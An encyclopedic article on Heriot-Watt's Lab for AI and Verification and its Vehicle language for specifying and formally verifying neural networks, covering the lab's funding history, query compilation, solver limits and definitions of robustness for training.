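# The Lab for AI and Verification at Heriot-Watt University and the Vehicle specification language

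## The lab, its people and the problem it works on

The Lab for AI and Verification (LAIV) is a research group that the computer scientist Ekaterina Komendantskaya founded at Heriot-Watt University, Edinburgh, in 2019. It works on mathematical proofs that neural networks behave as their users require. Its best-known product is Vehicle, a language for writing these requirements. A user writes a requirement once, and Vehicle translates it for the software that trains the network, the software that checks it, and the software in which people write proofs about the larger system around it.

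### Why testing is not enough

A neural network is a function that takes a list of m numbers and returns a list of n numbers, written f: ℝᵐ → ℝⁿ. The inputs might be the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and the outputs a score for each thing the picture might show. Inside the network, simple units called neurons multiply their inputs by weights, add a constant (the bias), and pass the sum through a fixed "activation function" to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights automatically until the outputs fit a collection of examples.

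The examples cover almost none of the possible inputs. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, holds 70,000 images of 28 by 28 pixels. With 256 shades of grey per pixel, there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images of that size, so a few million extra tests would still leave almost all of them untested. Networks do make mistakes on inputs that the examples don't cover. *Neural Network Verification for the Masses (of AI graduates)* (Komendantskaya, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) shows a network that reads a handwritten 0 correctly but, after a barely noticeable change to the pixels, reads it as a 3 with 92% confidence. Such inputs seldom turn up by chance, but they are still a risk because an attacker can search for them.

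Neural network verification replaces the sample of tests with a proof about every input in a stated range. The user gives a condition P on the inputs and a condition Q on the outputs, and the problem, as Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, set it out, is to decide whether

∀x ∈ ℝᵐ: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)).

In words: whenever the input satisfies P, the output satisfies Q. Such a precise statement is a specification, and an input that satisfies P while its output breaks Q is a counterexample. The field's oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, uses a network that models an aircraft's collision-avoidance controller. It takes five measurements of the aircraft and an intruder, such as distance and angle, and returns one of five pieces of advice. One of the nine properties its engineers wrote concerns an intruder directly ahead and closing: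 the network must never advise "clear of conflict". Another common specification is robustness, the requirement that small changes to an input do not change the output much. Around a chosen input x̂ it reads

∀x: ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε ⇒ ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ,

where the double bars measure distance and ε and δ are small numbers that the user picks.

The smallest example in Komendantskaya and colleagues' paper is a single neuron, simple enough to verify by hand, trained to compute the logical "and" of two inputs, A and B. The trained neuron computes the sum −0.184 + 0.194A + 0.195B (rounded here) and outputs 1 when that sum is zero or more. Suppose it must output 1 whenever A and B are both at least 0.7. Both weights are positive, so the sum is smallest when A and B are exactly 0.7, where it is about 0.088. Since this is above zero, the neuron meets the requirement for all of the infinitely many inputs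 in that range.

This shortcut does not work for larger networks, because their activation functions make the response nonlinear and the worst case can occur anywhere in the range. Checking these networks requires software. A solver is a program that searches automatically for a counterexample and either finds one or shows that none exists. Z3 is a general-purpose solver, while Marabou and more than a dozen others are built for neural networks. In an interactive theorem prover, such as Agda or Rocq (formerly Coq), a person builds the proof and the machine checks each step. Provers can express almost any mathematics, including claims about a whole vehicle and the road it drives on, but the person has to do much of the work. Solvers run without this help but accept only a narrow class of questions.

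LAIV works largely on the gaps between these tools. Cordeiro and colleagues, among them Komendantskaya, list where results fail to carry over from one tool to another. The property a network learns in training may differ from the one a solver checks later. The solver may use exact real numbers while the deployed network computes with rounded ones. A network is also usually one part of a bigger program with its own requirements.

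### From student projects to a language

According to Heriot-Watt University's *Lab For AI Verification (LAIV)*, the lab was first intended as a local hub where researchers and students from the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics and the National Robotarium could meet logicians and programming-language experts. Heriot-Watt had opened more than a dozen master's degrees in AI and robotics, but such courses did not routinely teach verification. Students in the 2018–19 intake wanted to write dissertations on it, so LAIV gave them seminars and reading groups in place of the missing courses.

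The 2019 paper came out of that teaching and describes trials of three sets of tools on the "and" neuron. The first joins Python, which AI students already know, to Z3. Students could learn it quickly, but Z3 did not analyse the neuron itself. It could only generate points in the range, 0.05 apart, which Python then fed to the neuron one by one. A run with no failures covered the points in between only if a separate pen-and-paper argument held. The connection between the two programs was also fragile, and changing Z3's output from 20 decimal places to 10 was enough to cause a crash.

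In Coq the neuron is a mathematical object inside the prover, so a person can prove lemmas about it directly, or about all neurons of its type. But Coq was bad at plain calculation. When run to compute the neuron's output for the inputs 1 and 1, it printed a few hundred lines of half-evaluated code, and a direct proof that the answer is 1 was infeasible. The last candidate was F\*, a Microsoft language that works much like a prover and uses Z3 for arithmetic. F\* proved automatically that the neuron gives the right answer for all real inputs within 0.3 of 1, without a grid of points or an argument on paper.

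The paper's trial is tiny, with only one neuron, and it does not measure how students got on, but it describes the design the lab has pursued since, a language with the precision of a prover that passes the hard arithmetic to a solver. According to an Imperial College London project page, the lab's first infrastructure used F\* and a similar language, Liquid Haskell. In September 2021, at an AISEC workshop in Edinburgh, the lab's Matthew Daggitt presented Vehicle as a "proposed programming language", and Wen Kokke spoke about plans for it and the difficulty of connecting provers to solvers.

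### The people

Komendantskaya works on logic and programming languages and now holds chairs at both Heriot-Watt and the University of Southampton. Daggitt came to the lab as a research associate after a Cambridge doctorate on network routing protocols, and has since moved to the University of Western Australia. He has run the development of Agda's standard library since 2017. Kokke, who divided her time between Edinburgh and Heriot-Watt, is now at Well-Typed, a consultancy for the programming language Haskell. Robert Atkey, a specialist in type systems (the rules a language uses to reject ill-formed programs before they run), is at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow. Of these four, only Komendantskaya has a post in Edinburgh, so LAIV is better described as a network of collaborators than as a group based at Heriot-Watt.

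Heriot-Watt still has a local group. A poster from the university's Dependable Systems Group lists eight LAIV members, including Rob Stewart, a co-author of the 2019 paper, and Kathrin Stark, who works on theorem proving. Doctoral students have done much of the research. Marco Casadio worked on training neural networks to obey logical constraints and on applying this to text, and Natalia Slusarz worked on neural network verification. Remi Desmartin did a master's project with Imandra, a company that makes a theorem prover of the same name, and then a doctorate that Imandra funded. *Formal Verification for Safer Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Desmartin, 2024) lists Komendantskaya, Stark and Imandra's Grant Passmore as his supervisors.

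### AISEC: what it promised and what came of it

Most of this group came together under one grant project, AISEC ("AI Secure and Explainable by Construction"). The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, funded it and three sister projects on AI and cyber-security under a call described in EnnCore's *Security for all in an AI enabled society*. LAIV led AISEC, working with Heriot-Watt's natural language group and teams at Edinburgh and Strathclyde.

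Sources give different figures for the project's funding. The University of Southampton's staff profile, *Professor Ekaterina Komendantskaya*, describes it as a £3 million project. Imperial's page gives £800,000 for grant EP/T026952/1, and the University of Edinburgh's *AISEC* record lists two awards to Edinburgh, £382,190 and £456,154. These figures need not conflict, because funders often split a joint project into one grant per university. But if the £800,000 is Heriot-Watt's share, the three awards total about £1.64 million, and Strathclyde would have needed more than either partner to bring the total to £3 million. The £3 million may include other kinds of funding, and is best read as the project leader's own figure.

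The records also give different end dates for AISEC, which started on 1 September 2020. One Edinburgh record gives 31 August 2023, and another from the University of Edinburgh gives 31 December 2024. An extension would explain the difference, and the project was still announcing results on its news page in September 2024.

AISEC promised a path from "policy to property", a development environment in which lawyers, security experts and engineers could start from a law or company policy and end with an AI system checked against it. Industrial partners would help to build the environment and test it on self-driving cars and chatbots. The project named twelve partners, including Amazon, Apple and Google, though being listed shows a company's goodwill more than its use of the work. HORIBA MIRA, a vehicle-engineering firm, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, Syselek and Thales were scheduled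 to introduce themselves at the industrial board's 2021 meeting, but only the first two are among the twelve.

The second half of that path exists. A later project description from the University of Southampton identifies the promised environment as Vehicle, which takes a formal property and checks a network against it. Work on the first half, from legal text to formal property, got much less far. Scott McLachlan, a researcher at Edinburgh, presented a method at the 2021 workshop for breaking road rules down into structured English and then into true-or-false logic. His worked example ended in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, rather than a specification for a neural network. Vehicle is also not a tool for lawyers. Cordeiro and colleagues describe it as a "higher-order and dependently-typed functional language", which few people outside programming-language research would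 be comfortable using.

The legal team mostly produced advice to governments and professions rather than software that turns policies into checked properties. AISEC's *Engagement and Impact* page lists a response to a British consultation on self-driving vehicles, a contribution to an expert report on new technology in Scottish policing, and guidelines on lawyers' use of AI. This work may well have been useful.

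### Ties to Marabou's makers and to British formal methods

Vehicle calls the solver Marabou to search for counterexamples. Guy Katz's group at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem develops Marabou, so the lab depends closely on their work. Katz was an academic partner in AISEC, and his colleague Omri Isac did two internships under it. Both co-authored the 2025 paper with Cordeiro.

Katz also took part in one of two smaller projects that LAIV ran with support from VeTSS, a British research institute for verified software. The project addressed what Imperial College London calls "the problem of the missing spec". Engineers train a network on data because nobody can write down the correct answer for every input, so it is unclear what to prove about the network. The project set out to find and formalise more properties worth proving for autonomous systems.

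The other VeTSS project, with David Aspinall of Edinburgh, began from a difference between neural networks and ordinary programs. A verifier normally has to check a program as written. But a continuum of network weights fits the data about equally well, and the user seldom cares which set is deployed, so if one network fails the check, it is legitimate to train another that passes. This cycle of training and checking was named "continuous verification", and it is why Vehicle deals with training. The project's experiments showed that even a property as simple as robustness can be encoded in training in several ways, and that choosing among them has many pitfalls. The two projects list the same two publications, one written jointly with Katz, so they look like parts of a single effort.

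The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another British public funder, funds the lab's newer theoretical work through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. Komendantskaya and Atkey lead a project on quantitative predicate logic, in which a statement can have a numerical value instead of being true or false. Their partners are Matteo Capucci and Radu Mardare. Mardare spoke at LAIV's seminar in 2021 about a related idea, the use of equations to state that two things are within a given distance of each other rather than equal.

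Sources differ on whether this project is still running, but it probably is, with an extension that the University of Strathclyde has not recorded. Strathclyde's *Grants* page gives its dates as 12 September 2024 to 31 August 2025, yet still lists it under current grants. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* list marked it as active in August 2026, and Komendantskaya's home page, *Ekaterina Komendantskaya*, describes it in the present tense beside events of 2026. In May 2026 ARIA rewrote its plan for the wider programme to concentrate on mathematical tools and cybersecurity, but said that contracts in the tools strand, which includes this project, would not change.

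### Who uses Vehicle

In September 2024 AISEC announced that Vehicle was being used to teach doctoral students, and linked this to D2AIR, a four-year training centre for dependable robotics that Heriot-Watt and Edinburgh run together. According to the University of Southampton's project description, AISEC also built, tested and used its environment with industrial partners, but the description doesn't name any firms or give a number of users. Both claims come from the developers. Two of the partners, the oilfield-services company Schlumberger (now SLB) and Imandra, have also sponsored doctoral students in the lab. Sponsorship doesn't show that a company uses Vehicle, and use by a partner would be little evidence that an unconnected firm would adopt it. Vehicle also has a competitor in CAISAR, a French platform with its own specification language. Cordeiro and colleagues, who include people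 from both projects, judge that CAISAR connects to many more tools. CAISAR can also make several solvers work together on one problem, which Vehicle cannot.

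## Writing a specification in Vehicle and checking a network against it

### The embedding gap

People state requirements in metres, radians or yes-or-no answers, while a neural network takes a list of plain numbers. Engineers usually rescale these numbers, often to between 0 and 1, because networks perform best on inputs of similar size. In *Vehicle*, the paper behind a 2025 invited talk, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues call the quantities that people understand the problem space and the rescaled, unitless numbers the embedding space. An embedding function e converts problem-space quantities into the network's numbers, and an unembedding function u converts the network's output back. With a network f inside an ordinary program s, the whole system is s(u ∘ f ∘ e), where ∘ means that each function takes its input from the one on its right.

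A safety proof for this system has three parts:

- If a controller meets a requirement Φ, written in problem-space terms, the whole system is safe.
- If a network meets a condition Ξ, written in embedding-space numbers, it meets Φ once e and u are attached.
- The trained network f meets Ξ.

Theorem provers are good at proving properties of the whole system, and solvers at proving properties of f. Neither is good at linking Φ and Ξ. Solvers cannot reason about arbitrary conversion code. In a prover, somebody would have to write Ξ by hand, and Ξ may involve tens of thousands of inputs that have no units and mean nothing to a reader. The embedding gap is this lack of a practical way to connect the two proofs.

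Even a yes-or-no input causes problems, such as one that Cordeiro and colleagues describe, where "yes" is coded as 0 and "no" as 1. A solver can treat the two values as separate cases, but every extra case makes the search require much more computation. The usual shortcut allows any value between 0 and 1, so the solver may report a failure at 0.97, which means neither yes nor no.

Without a common language, an engineer has to write the requirement three times, as a loss function for the training library, a query for the solver, and a theorem in the prover. The engineer has to rely on their own judgement to make sure the three agree, which is hard to check by eye because they look so different. Robustness can be stated in one line of mathematics, but in Cordeiro and colleagues' example, the solver query for a network with 792 inputs is a couple of thousand lines long.

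### The language

In Vehicle, the engineer writes Φ, e and u once, in problem-space units, and a compiler works out Ξ. Daggitt and colleagues demonstrate this on a car that drives along a straight road 6 metres wide in a shifting cross-wind. A neural network takes the current and previous readings of a slightly inaccurate position sensor, c and p, and returns a change in sideways velocity, y. The proof that the car stays on the road needs the network to satisfy

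if |c| ≤ 3.25 and |p| ≤ 3.25, then −1.25 < y + 2c − p < 1.25.

The figure 3.25 is the 3 metres from the centre of the road to its edge plus the sensor's largest error of 0.25 metres. The expression 2c − p equals c + (c − p), which is the car's next position if it drifts as far as it did in the last step. So the network has to cancel this predicted distance from the centre to within 1.25 metres.

A Vehicle specification of this requirement, adapted from the published one, looks like this:

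```
type Readings = Tensor Real [2]
current  = 0
previous = 1

@network
controller : Readings -> Tensor Real [1]

rescale : Readings -> Readings
rescale x = foreach i . (x ! i + 4) / 8

nearCentre : Readings -> Bool
nearCentre x = forall i . -3.25 <= x ! i <= 3.25

cancelsDrift : Readings -> Bool
cancelsDrift x =
  -1.25 < controller (rescale x) ! 0 + 2 * (x ! current) - x ! previous < 1.25

@property
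safe : Bool
safe = forall x . nearCentre x => cancelsDrift x
```

A tensor is an array of numbers, and `x ! i` picks out element i of x. The `@network` declaration gives only the type of the network, which here takes two numbers and returns one. The engineer supplies the trained network file when running the compiler, so the same specification can be used to check many candidate networks. `@property` marks a statement to check. The engineer can also supply other values when running the compiler. `@parameter` declares a value such as the ε in a robustness requirement, and `@dataset` declares a collection too large to write out, such as the images around which robustness has to hold.

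The `forall` in `nearCentre` ranges over the two positions in the array, which the compiler can list. In `safe`, it ranges over the infinitely many possible pairs of readings, so only a solver can check the claim. Vehicle also has `exists`, for claims that at least one value meets a condition.

Vehicle is dependently typed, so a type can contain values, in this case the size of an array. The compiler therefore catches mismatched sizes before any solver runs. If the engineer set `previous` to 5, the specification would fail to compile, because an array of length 2 has no element 5. Vehicle's official tutorial gives a similar example with the aircraft network ACAS Xu. But the types do not track units. An engineer who wrote `controller x` instead of `controller (rescale x)` would get no error, because the compiler treats both metres and rescaled numbers as real numbers. The conversion is visible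 in the specification, but a human reader has to notice if it is missing.

### Two queries for the car

Marabou searches for numbers that satisfy a list of inequalities. Vehicle therefore has to give it inequalities that describe a failure of the network, written in terms of the network's inputs, x₀ = (c + 4)/8 and x₁ = (p + 4)/8.

The range of the readings is easy to convert. A reading of −3.25 becomes 0.75/8 = 0.09375, and a reading of 3.25 becomes 7.25/8 = 0.90625. For the rest, c = 8x₀ − 4 and p = 8x₁ − 4, so 2c − p = 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4. Putting this into the requirement and adding 4 throughout gives

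2.75 < 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y < 5.25.

The network breaks the requirement if the middle expression is 2.75 or less, or if it is 5.25 or more. Each possibility becomes a query, and both queries also require x₀ and x₁ to lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625:

- 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≤ 2.75
- −16x₀ + 8x₁ − y ≤ −5.25

In both queries, y is the network's output for x₀ and x₁. If Marabou shows that neither query has a solution, the network meets the requirement for every pair of readings in the range. This result applies only to the network and assumes that it computes with exact real numbers. Showing that the car stays on the road requires a separate proof.

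Suppose instead that Marabou found a solution with x₀ = 0.75, x₁ = 0.5 and y = −2. Vehicle would convert the inputs back into readings of 2 metres and 0 metres. An engineer can then see that the car is heading for 4 metres from the centre and the network corrects by only 2.

In *Vehicle*, an earlier paper with the same short title, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022) used a network that took inputs in metres, so their queries had bounds of ±3.25 and there was no rescaling to undo. They chose Marabou because the last inequality in each query mixes inputs with outputs. Many other solvers at the time could only compute the region of outputs that a region of inputs leads to, so they could not handle such an inequality.

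### How the compiler gets there

*Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) describes the general procedure. VNN-LIB is the common query format for neural network solvers, and the current version of the paper targets VNN-LIB 2.0.

The compiler first evaluates the specification as far as it can without a value for x, replacing names such as `nearCentre` with their definitions until only logic, arithmetic and calls to the network remain. It turns "every x meets the requirement" into "some x breaks it", and pushes the negation inwards until it reaches the individual inequalities. It then replaces each call to the network with new variables for the input and the output, and records an equation between the input variables and the argument of the original call.

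The compiler must still eliminate the problem-space variables, because a VNN-LIB query may mention only the network's inputs and outputs. Suppose a specification feeds a network the sum and difference of two quantities, a and b. The compiler solves the equations x₀ = a + b and x₁ = a − b to get a = (x₀ + x₁)/2 and b = (x₀ − x₁)/2, then substitutes these wherever a and b appear. This is Gaussian elimination, the school method for simultaneous equations. For inequalities, Daggitt and colleagues' 2025 paper uses Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which pairs each lower bound on a variable with each upper bound. For example, it eliminates a by combining 3 ≤ a and a ≤ x₀ into 3 ≤ x₀.

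Solving for every number separately would be far too slow, because Gaussian elimination can take time proportional to the cube of the number of variables, and even a small MNIST image has 784 pixels. The compiler therefore tries to solve for a whole array at once, and breaks it into rows and then single numbers only if that fails. It also merges calls to the network that must have equal inputs, since each extra copy of the network can multiply the solver's work.

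The result is a tree whose leaves are queries and whose branches show whether to combine their answers with "and" or "or". Vehicle runs the solver on the queries, works out from the answers whether the property holds, and translates any counterexample back into problem-space units.

The tutorial shows this last step on an ACAS Xu network and the rule about an intruder directly ahead. The network fails, and Vehicle reports an intruder about 1,800 metres away, with its angle, heading and speed. The reported heading is 3.0999973 radians, but the specification requires at least 3.10, so this input is not strictly a counterexample. Rounding is the likely cause. The field's annual solver contest now requires a counterexample's input to lie within the stated range with no tolerance, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition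 (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

### Compile times and VNN-LIB 2.0

The compiler is fast on the specifications its developers tested. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey compiled all ten ACAS Xu properties into 42 queries in 0.47 seconds on an ordinary laptop processor. For robustness and for monotonicity (the requirement that a larger input never gives a smaller output), they varied the number of inputs from 100 to 6,000, and compilation time grew in proportion. When they forced the compiler to solve for single numbers, compiling the robustness specification became impractical even for fairly small networks. These times exclude the solver, which often takes much longer. They also tested far fewer inputs than the roughly 150,000 in a full-size colour photograph. Compilation is still very slow in the worst case.

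Version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB standard could let Vehicle use solvers other than Marabou. Daggitt (2025) announced it that December in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the old version limited each query to one network and had no formal grammar, so solvers came to accept incompatible variants of it. The new version allows several networks in a query and defines exactly what each query means. It also requires users to state the type of number they mean. A user who chooses `real` explicitly allows the solver to ignore rounding, and accepts that the result may not hold for the network as it actually runs.

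Solver developers have adopted the format quickly. All 24 benchmarks in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 came in a 2.0 version, and the tools could read most of them. Vehicle has only partly moved to it. *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems* (Daggitt, 2026), a talk from June, lists VNN-LIB 2.0 queries as Vehicle's output for verification but works through the car example in Marabou's format. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification...*, a paper published in August, also name Marabou as the solver. So Vehicle can write the common format, but its published results for the car still depend on one solver, which was not among the 13 tools in the 2026 contest. Depending on one solver is a real disadvantage when new ones appear so quickly. The contest's runner-up, vibecheck, did not exist a year earlier, and its developers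 built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

### What Vehicle cannot check

Vehicle makes queries easier to write and results easier to read, but it relies on its solver, Marabou, for proofs and cannot prove anything that Marabou cannot. Two kinds of specification fail for this reason.

Marabou accepts only linear conditions, in which variables may be added or multiplied by constants. A condition that multiplies one variable by another, such as speed by time, is non-linear, and Vehicle rejects it when Marabou is the solver. Vehicle's newer compilation algorithm can pass non-linear conditions to a solver that supports them, though such solvers are still rare. VNN-COMP 2026 included a non-linear cruise-control benchmark.

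The other limit, on alternating quantifiers, is harder to remove. An example is "For every position of the car, there is a steering command that brings it back", where "there is" falls inside "for every". Solvers can check only whether some set of values satisfies the conditions, and VNN-LIB 2.0 can express only queries of that form. No single query of that form captures the statement.

Some example specifications run to more than 300 lines, and the multiplication that causes a rejection may be several definitions deep, so users need to be told where it is. Vehicle finds it by running its type checker again with different rules. This second run replaces all the ordinary types with new ones that record whether each expression is linear and which quantifiers it contains. Because the type checker derives each type from the parts of the expression, it leaves a chain of reasons leading back to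 the source of the problem, which Vehicle turns into the error message. According to Daggitt and colleagues' 2026 paper, the compiler uses the same method to find which parts of a specification are differentiable, for training, and to prepare specifications for theorem provers.

### How large a network solvers can handle

The car's network in the 2022 paper had over 20,000 nodes, which its developers called "complete overkill" for such a simple task. They wanted to show that the method could handle larger networks than theorem provers could. By 2025, the largest network anyone had verified in a theorem prover had a few hundred neurons.

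Solvers go much further, but parameter counts (the number of weights and biases) are a poor guide to how far. The networks in the VNN-COMP 2026 benchmarks range from 100 parameters to the 138 million of VGGNet16, an image classifier, though solvers may not have answered every question posed about them. Some of the VGGNet16 questions let only one pixel change, which is far easier than letting all 150,528 input values vary. Another benchmark reaches 67 million parameters but has only two inputs. Two vision transformers, which use the same kind of architecture as large language models, have only about 70,000 parameters because their designers cut down the layers to make verification feasible. These networks classify only about 60% of their test images correctly. Today's solvers are a good match for small controllers like the car's, with a handful of inputs, but modern language models, with billions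 of parameters, are far out of reach.

### CAISAR and DNNV

Vehicle's closest rivals also let users write specifications at a higher level than solver queries. CAISAR's language derives from WhyML, an established language for verifying ordinary programs. Like Vehicle's language, it can refer to datasets and reuse definitions. CAISAR's main strength is its wide choice of solvers. According to its change log, by June 2023 it already supported α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP 2026, and could translate networks for general-purpose solvers. Cordeiro and colleagues credit CAISAR, but not Vehicle, with some progress on the mismatch between exact and rounded arithmetic. CAISAR specifications can use 64-bit floating-point numbers, whereas Vehicle's assume real numbers. However, CAISAR's types do not record array sizes, so some mistakes that Vehicle catches early would surface only later.

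The DNNV framework also aims to make different solvers usable from one place. It is based on Python, which most machine-learning engineers already know. Its property language is simpler, and Cordeiro and colleagues note that it lacks quantifiers and strong typing.

Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey argue that both tools avoid the hard part of compilation by restricting what users can write. In general, a specification cannot rescale its inputs before passing them to the network, so users cannot state requirements in physical units. They also write that neither tool can handle more than one network, or more than one use of the same network. This is out of date for CAISAR, whose 2.0 release notes describe verifying several networks at once by merging them into one new network file when the specification fits certain patterns. The Vehicle developers' objection to merging is still partly valid, because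 the user verifies a different file from the one they deploy, and the solver cannot reuse results from one copy of a network for another.

This criticism comes from a competitor, but the tools do differ over units. Cordeiro and colleagues, who include CAISAR's developers, also list Vehicle as the only tool that addresses the embedding gap. For a robustness check on an image classifier, where the inputs are already pixels, CAISAR's choice of solvers probably matters more. Vehicle is better when the requirement is about metres or speeds, or when the result must be used in a larger proof.

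### Which parts of the compiler have a proof

A mistake in the compiler could make Marabou prove the wrong property, so the developers have tried to prove the translation correct. They gave exact mathematical meanings to Vehicle's core language, the loss functions and the solver queries. They then proved in the theorem prover Agda that the translations into loss functions and queries are sound. They also proved that the results of the two translations are equivalent in a general sense, so that training and checking use the same property.

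The proofs do not cover the whole compiler. Daggitt and Kokke wrote the working compiler in Haskell, separately from the Agda model, so a programming mistake could still make the two behave differently. The faster compilation algorithm has only an informal soundness argument, which relies on each step being simple enough to check separately. Its developers leave the formal proof to future work. Roy and colleagues have written the whole VNN-LIB 2.0 standard in Agda, which gives such a proof a precise target. The developers also have not proved the correctness of the part of the compiler that writes code for theorem provers.

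## Choosing a property and training a network to satisfy it

The car controller has a natural specification because the width of the road determines how far the car may drift. An image classifier has no such specification, so engineers use robustness instead, which means that an image almost identical to a labelled example should get almost the same answer.

### Four definitions of robustness

"Almost the same answer" can mean several things. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, found that the usual ways of training robust networks rely on four definitions of robustness. All four apply to every input x within a distance ε of an example x̂, but each sets a different condition on the output f(x).

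| Definition | Requirement | Training methods that serve it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | the correct class has the highest score in f(x) | data augmentation |
| Strong classification robustness | the correct class scores at least η | a loss built from the requirement |
| Standard robustness | ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ | adversarial training, or a loss built from the requirement |
| Lipschitz robustness | ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L‖x − x̂‖ | limits on the weights, or a loss built from the requirement |

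Data augmentation adds altered copies of the examples to the training data, with their labels unchanged. Adversarial training looks for the most harmful alteration of each example and trains on that. The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It calculates how the network's error changes with each pixel, moves the image a small step in the direction that increases the error, pulls it back if it is more than ε from the original, and repeats.

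Some of the definitions imply others. If a network has Lipschitz robustness for L = 10 and ε = 0.1, its output can change by at most 1, so it also has standard robustness for δ = 1. The reverse doesn't hold, because standard robustness allows the full change δ even for a tiny change in the input. Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if the scores are probabilities and η is above 0.5, since no other class can then score higher.

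Standard and classification robustness don't imply each other. Suppose a network gives a blurred digit a 51% chance of being a 7. If a small alteration lowers this to 49%, the output has hardly changed but the answer may change to 9, which violates only classification robustness. If the alteration raises it to 91%, the answer is still 7 but the output has changed a lot, which violates only standard robustness.

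Casadio and colleagues tested how much this matters on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and German traffic signs. They trained small networks with 30 hidden neurons in four ways and used Marabou to check 200 test images from each collection, with ε = 0.1, δ = 10 and L = 10. No network satisfied Lipschitz robustness for any image. The table gives the percentage of images that passed the other two checks, for clothing and then for signs.

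| Property checked | Ordinary training | Trained for strong classification | Trained for standard | Trained for Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 1.5 / 0.5 | 2.0 / 1.0 | 2.0 / 3.0 | 34.0 / 4.5 |
| Standard | 0.5 / 0.0 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 65.8 / 24.0 | 100.0 / 97.0 |

A network trained for one definition of robustness can therefore fail almost completely on another. The clothing network trained for standard robustness passed that check on about two thirds of the images, but the classification check on only 2%. Ordinary testing would have missed most of these failures. When Casadio and colleagues sampled random alterations instead of using a solver, the networks met standard robustness in 100% of cases and strong classification robustness in over 98%.

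They recommend training for Lipschitz robustness and verifying standard robustness, on the principle that training for a stronger property makes a weaker one easier to prove. The results fit this advice, but the comparison was uneven because Lipschitz training aimed to keep the output change below 1, while standard training allowed a change of 10. Standard training with a limit of 1 might have done just as well.

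The poor results for strong classification robustness may also come from the set-up. Marabou could not handle softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, so the networks output raw scores between −100 and 100. On that scale, a class can meet the 0.52 threshold used in training while another class scores higher. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) also use raw scores in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, and for this reason they call classification robustness stronger than strong classification robustness.

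Casadio and colleagues advise against both classification definitions because they can impose contradictory requirements. If two examples with different labels are close together, an image between them may have to receive both labels. This is a fair objection for ambiguous data, but most users of a classifier care whether the label is right, and standard robustness doesn't guarantee that. The clothing network trained for Lipschitz robustness passed the standard check on every image but passed the classification check on only a third.

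### Turning a specification into a loss

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the examples. It seldom produces a network that passes verification, as the first column of results shows. Property-driven training adds a second number, which measures how badly the network breaks the specification:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × (largest penalty found for any x in the range).

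The weight λ sets the balance between the two. PGD usually searches for the largest penalty, and training then changes the network's weights to reduce it.

A differentiable logic defines the penalty. It has a rule for each part of a specification, so a compiler can translate the whole by translating each part. DL2, which Marc Fischer and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives a true statement the value 0 and a false one a positive penalty. Fuzzy logics, of which Gödel's is one of the simplest, are much older and give each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1.

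| Statement | DL2 penalty | Gödel degree of truth |
|---|---|---|
| a ≤ b | a − b if a is larger, otherwise 0 | 1 if true; for positive a > b, 1 − (a − b)/(a + b) |
| A and B | A + B | the smaller of A and B |
| A or B | A × B | the larger of A and B |
| not A | no general rule; the compiler reverses the comparison | 1 − A |

The car's network must keep y + 2c − p between −1.25 and 1.25, where c and p are the current and previous readings and y is the network's output. If c = 3, p = 2 and y = −2, the expression equals −2 + 6 − 2 = 2. This satisfies the lower limit, so the DL2 penalty for that limit is 0. It exceeds the upper limit by 0.75, so the penalty for that limit is 0.75, which is also the total.

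For these readings, the penalty equals y + 2.75 while y is above the upper limit, so it rises and falls by the same amount as y. Training changes the weights to reduce the penalty, which lowers y. The penalty is 0.65 when y is −2.1 and reaches 0 when y is −2.75. In Gödel's logic, the upper limit has a degree of truth of 1 − 0.75/3.25, or about 0.77, and the lower limit has 1. The whole requirement gets the smaller value, 0.77, and training changes the weights to raise it towards 1.

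Vehicle does this translation automatically. Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023), in *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, extended Vehicle to compile a specification into a Python loss function using any of several logics. An engineer can also define a new logic inside a Vehicle specification by expressing "true", "and", "≤" and the other pieces as arithmetic. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, give an example definition of about twenty lines.

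### Properties that no logic can combine

Since the rules can be chosen freely, researchers have looked for the best set. Three properties of "and" seem desirable:

- Idempotence means that "A and A" has the same value as A, so repeating a condition changes nothing.
- Associativity means that the placing of brackets in "A and B and C" doesn't matter.
- Shadow-lifting means that improving any one condition improves the value of the whole.

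DL2 adds the penalties for each condition, so reducing any one penalty reduces the total (a property called shadow-lifting), but a condition written twice counts double. Gödel's logic takes the smallest truth value, so repeating a condition has no effect (it is idempotent), but improving any condition except the worst does not change the loss.

Péter Varnai and Dimos Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that no logic can have all three properties. There is a short argument if shadow-lifting means that the result always rises when either part rises. Write a ∘ b for the value of "A and B". Associativity and idempotence give a ∘ (a ∘ b) = (a ∘ a) ∘ b = a ∘ b. If a ∘ b and b were different, combining a with the larger one would give a larger result, so they must be equal. The same argument from the other side shows that a ∘ b equals a. Any two values would then be equal, which is absurd.

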